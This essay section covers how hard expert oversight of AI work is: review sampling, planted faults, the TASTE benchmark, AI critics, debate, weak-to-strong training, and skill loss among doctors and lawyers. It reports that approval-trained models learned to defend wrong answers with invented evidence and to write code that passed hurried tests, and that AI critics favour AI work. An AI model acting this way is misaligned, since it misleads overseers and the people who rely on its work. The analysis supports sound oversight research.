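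| Task | Source of the training score | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions | Chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points |

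The models' accuracy barely changed, so better work explained almost none of the extra approval. When answering questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests a hurried judge would try.

Those models were tiny by today's standards, and findings about language models often don't hold for newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. The size of the effect in current models is therefore uncertain, but the cause remains wherever the score comes from people's approval.

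Time pressure was probably a large part of the problem. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The judges might have done much better with an hour each, but experts don't have that much time to spare.

### More work than experts can read

Suppose that AI systems in one profession produce 200,000 documents a week, and that an expert needs half an hour to check one. Checking them all would take 100,000 hours. If experts can spare 10,000 hours a week, they can check 20,000 documents, or 10%. If they catch 60% of the faults in what they read, the share of all faults they find is

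0.10 × 0.60 = 6%

If one document in 20 has a fault, 10,000 documents are faulty each week. The reviewers find 600 of them, and the other 9,400 go out. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Documents checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 6% |
| AI output doubles | 5% | 3% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of the faults they could see | 10% | 9% |
| A review takes 15 minutes and is just as good | 20% | 12% |
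| Reviewers read the riskiest tenth, which contains half the faults | 10% | 30% |

Better reviewers make little difference here because 90% of the documents go unread. Choosing the right documents to review helps much more, but that requires a way to predict which ones contain faults.

Checking a random 10% of documents misses most faults, but it is a good way to estimate how common they are. If the reviewers flag 3% of the documents they read and catch 60% of faults, the true fault rate is about 5%. With 20,000 documents in the sample, this estimate would be quite precise if the 60% catch rate were right.

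Someone can estimate the 60% catch rate by planting documents with known faults. If the reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted faults, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. Reading the planted documents takes 100 of the 10,000 hours. An expert has to plant the faults, because clumsy ones would be easier to catch and would make the reviewers look better than they are.

Without planted faults, a fall in corrections is easy to misread. If reviewers used to flag 3% of documents and now flag 1.5%, the AI may have halved its faults, or the reviewers may be tired and catching only 30% of faults. This matters when organisations use correction rates to decide how much freedom to give an agent, as Utah does with the staged review of its prescribing pilots. Weber and Taneja, whose apprentice system gains independence partly by needing fewer corrections, acknowledge the problem,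 recommend regular planted checks and treat reviewers' attention as something to monitor.

### Standards that experts cannot write down

A rubric lets a few experts guide many judgments, but they first have to agree on what good work is and put it into words. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. In research, where much of the skill is choosing what to work on, experts may agree even less.

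*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues found that the researchers at first agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They had a written rubric, which described a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. Agreement reached 68% for scores that a researcher had revised after discussion and was strongly confident about. Every other combination of confidence and discussion gave between 42% and 59%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others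 arose because someone had misread the proposal.

They then built the test from the clearest cases, the 92 pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, the most of any AI model tested. The other leading models were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models that November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two other models scored near chance.

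Some of the models' failures are unrelated to taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the rubric, models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On pairs of proposals written for different questions, where that mistake matters less, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

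Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. From the models' explanations, Baig and colleagues concluded that the models often relied on shallow rules, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. This suggests that a handful of examples may not be enough to transfer expert taste, though Baig and colleagues tried only one way of presenting them.

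TASTE measures agreement with experts, which is not quite the same as good judgment. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The researchers spent only about six minutes alone and four in discussion on each proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with the labels could occasionally be right, but an overseer would need a better judge to know when.

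Even this small test took 90 hours of researchers' time. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on each of nine batches, producing 92 usable pairs. Reducing the uncertainty from ten points to three would require about 1,000 pairs and, at the same rate, nearly 1,000 hours from researchers in a small field.

Experts can still see weaknesses that polished writing might hide. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts also rated some proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Readers who take clear writing as a sign of sound thinking will therefore be misled more often by AI than by people.

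*IdeaTaste* also reduces the need for expert time by using later papers as its standard. Those papers show which ideas researchers took up, but not whether they were right to do so. Overseers can likewise judge by outcomes wherever events eventually settle a question, but by then the unsafe clause or treatment may already have caused harm.

### When checking is easier than doing

The first reply to these worries is that checking usually takes less skill and time than doing. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but the community behind the proof checker Lean needed a day to confirm the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. A lawyer might need a week to write a report on a target company's contracts and half a day to review one. At that rate, she could review ten times as many reports as she could write, but AI output could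 easily grow by more than that.

Developers can also make an agent's work easier to check. The agent can link each statement in its report to the supporting clause and list the contracts it did not read. A trainee could then do part of the review, leaving the expert to decide whether the report includes the right points.

This reply is strongest for errors that anyone can catch by looking something up, but those errors are also becoming rarer fastest. When researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023, 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same requests to recent models and found that they rarely invent references, though some models still do.

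In *The training crisis*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue that as AI makes fewer errors, the remaining ones become harder to catch. An invented citation is easy to spot, but only an experienced lawyer may notice a plausible clause that is slightly wrong for the deal. Fewer errors are better for clients. However, a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 documents may read the next one less carefully and miss an error they would once have caught.

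### AI critics and debate

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that the supervisor could not do or check unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the problem as correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it.

One approach is to have an AI critic read everything and pass the suspicious cases to people. In the review example, having people read the riskiest tenth of the documents raised the share of faults found from 6% to 30%, so even an imperfect critic could be very useful.

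*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026*, a summary of new research, describes an experiment with 11 deliberately sabotaged AI-safety codebases. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an unsabotaged one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People working with AI help scored slightly lower, perhaps because they could not tell which of the AI's warnings were justified.

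A critic model helps most when its blind spots differ from the author's. Suppose a model leaves an important contract out of 100 reports. If the critic has an independent 30% chance of overlooking each omission, it will catch about 70. If neither model learned why such contracts matter, the critic may catch almost none. Scarce expertise is likely to cause such shared errors, because developers train models on much of the same public material.

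AI critics also tend to favour AI work. Queen and Zou found that models' preference for their own output has grown stronger since researchers first reported it. Only three of 50 effects did so. Models can often tell when an AI wrote something. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were nearly perfect at telling which of 32 physics proposals an AI had written. A smaller model recognised only 67% of the AI-written ones, fewer than the four human experts did. Using a different company's model as the critic may reduce the bias towards AI work, but it will not supply knowledge that both companies' models lack.

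In debate, another form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which argument holds up. The judge does not have to find the mistakes because the opposing system can win by pointing them out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate.

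The test was favourable to debate because a quotation from the passage could settle many disputes. Two AI systems arguing about whether a seller will give way on a clause have no such text to quote. The judge would have to weigh two plausible accounts of how sellers behave, and she would need some of the merger lawyer's experience to do so. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could confirm that debate was leading judges towards the truth and not just towards the better speaker.

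### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

People may eventually have to supervise models that are better than they are at almost everything. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. To study the problem now, researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisor. It labels examples, often wrongly, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

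The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the accuracy the stronger model reaches with correct labels, and T is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, then the measure is

(T − W) / (S − W)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% right and the stronger one would reach 90% with correct labels, then reaching 89.1% recovers 29.1 of the 30 points, or 0.97. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes a study in which a team of AI agents working in parallel on the problem reached 0.97. The supervisor's mistakes had almost no effect on the stronger model's performance in that experiment.

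This may not carry over to human supervisors of legal or medical work. A model can average out its supervisors' random mistakes but not their consistent ones, such as approving any confident and well-formatted report. Wen's models learned to exploit such habits.

Calculating the measure also requires correct labels. In the experiment, researchers could compare many training methods and keep the one that recovered the most. If nobody can say which legal opinions are right, nobody can calculate S or T, so it is hard to know whether a method has worked. A developer could test its method on cases that experts can judge, then rely on it for harder ones. The developer would need fewer experts, but they would have to be very good, because any mistake in their labels affects the choice of method.

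### Losing skill by relying on AI

Today's experts learned their skills before AI could do much of the work. A study from Poland suggests that regular use of AI could weaken those skills quite quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres that began to use an AI system for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The system marks possible growths on the video. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

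Before the centres had the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI (145 of 648). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of six percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners who had never learned the skill.

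But the study is better evidence that the risk is real than of how large it is. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The study covers a few months at four centres and does not show whether the skill came back when doctors practised without the AI.

If doctors do lose this skill, their oversight of the AI will weaken. They will do worse when the AI is unavailable, and they will be less likely to notice a growth that it fails to mark. That second problem is hard to detect because doctors and the AI may still get good results together as long as the AI does well.

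Customer-support workers showed the opposite pattern. When their AI assistant went down, those who had followed its suggestions closely still worked faster than before they had it. The assistant suggested whole replies that workers could read, judge and remember, whereas the colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen, which may give doctors less reason to search for themselves.

### How lawyers learn judgment

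Experts retire, and their successors learn the job largely by doing its simpler parts. Roberts and Wilkins describe how this works in law. A first-year lawyer who reviews thousands of documents for a merger learns what a normal clause looks like and where risks are easy to miss. She drafts clauses, and a partner criticizes them heavily and explains why. After about ten years, a client will trust her opinion on a major decision.

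AI can now do much of law firms' document review, research and first drafting. Roberts and Wilkins argue that each firm has a good reason to hand that work over, since no managing partner would defend paying people to do it more slowly. A firm also doesn't need to train lawyers as long as it can hire trained ones from its competitors, but if every firm does this, eventually no firm will train them.

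The two kinds of skill also grow at different speeds. Roberts and Wilkins think an experienced partner can learn to use AI well within months, but that a few months of reviewing AI drafts cannot replace a decade of legal experience. The shortage would therefore be slow to appear and slow to fix. A profession that halved its intake in 2026 would have its usual number of ten-year lawyers until 2036. If it then noticed the problem and doubled its intake, the extra recruits would not have ten years' experience until 2046.

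Hiring data partly support the worry, though not specifically for law. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the first version of the paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such relative decline.

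They controlled for shocks that affected whole firms, but higher interest rates and the end of the tech hiring boom could still explain some of the gap. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours worked. Both studies cover a period when AI was much weaker than it is now. Fewer junior jobs would not cause a shortage of experts if the people hired learn faster than their predecessors.

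### AI as a teacher

Roberts and Wilkins think AI might replace part of the apprenticeship it disrupts. A trainee could practise hundreds of simulated negotiations, many more than she would meet in a few years of work, and an AI could compare her drafts with an expert's. They also admit that the old system was not especially good. Wilkins often points out that nobody has shown that exhausted junior lawyers learn efficiently by reading documents late at night.

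Earlier evidence suggests that AI can teach some expert habits. Guidance that GPT-4o drew from expert tutors' replies brought novices' scores close to the experts', though mostly by making the novices' replies warmer. Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey, suggests that much depends on the tool's design. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

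The hints prevented most of the harm but did not improve exam results. Designing them took teachers who knew where pupils go wrong, so AI teaching needs the same scarce expertise, though only once for many learners.

Roberts and Wilkins doubt that practice without consequences can fully replace real work. Trainees pay closer attention when a client's money is at stake, and pilots who have trained for years in simulators still fly as co-pilots before they captain an aircraft. Roberts and Wilkins leave open which mixture of simulation, mentoring and real cases would produce enough experts. Reviewing AI work could be part of that mixture. If an expert has planted faults in documents to test reviewers, trainees can search the same documents and learn immediately which faults they missed.

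### Does scarcity protect oversight by slowing AI?

Scarce expertise can make oversight easier in some cases, because AI that cannot learn a skill will produce less work for people to check. As long as an agent's merger reports are visibly poor, firms will use few of them, and lawyers will stay in practice by writing their own. The argument is strongest where the skill itself is dangerous. If making a dangerous pathogen takes laboratory know-how that nobody has written down, the gap in a model's training protects the public.

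The argument is weaker for ordinary professional work, because models learn to write like experts before they learn to judge like them. *IdeaTaste* found this pattern in research proposals. Scarce expertise slows the learning of judgment but has little effect on the learning of style, since models can learn style from any good professional writing. A firm may then adopt a model because its reports are cheap and look right, leaving reviewers with a large volume of work whose faults are hard to see.

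Training also takes expert time only once, while the time needed for review grows with the model's output. The earlier estimate was that covering a profession takes 800,000 hours of expert time, after which the model can serve every client in that profession. In this section's example, reviewers spend 520,000 hours a year checking 10% of the documents, and checking all of them would take 5.2 million. The same specialists may do both kinds of work, so a developer that pays well for training tasks could draw people away from review.

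Training methods that work around a shortage of expert demonstrations, such as practice against a grader, improve a model without increasing the number of people who can judge its work. The resulting gap between the model's skill and people's ability to judge it is small in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result, because the grader used in training can also be used for oversight. The gap is probably largest in work such as legal advice, where a model can learn much of the job from public text and rubrics but a client may take years to discover a mistake.

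AI research contains both kinds of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts at choosing experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Safety research also benefits when it has a clear measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in small models, and that the best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The improvements also held in a model 4.5 times larger.

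On TASTE, which has no such measure, the newest models do no better than guessing. If AI speeds up only the research whose results it can measure, much of the work on making models more capable will speed up, while some safety questions will still depend on human experts. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception in a model, which requires working out what the model believes and intends. An agent can lower a model's score on a test of deception, but someone still has to judge whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to pass the test.
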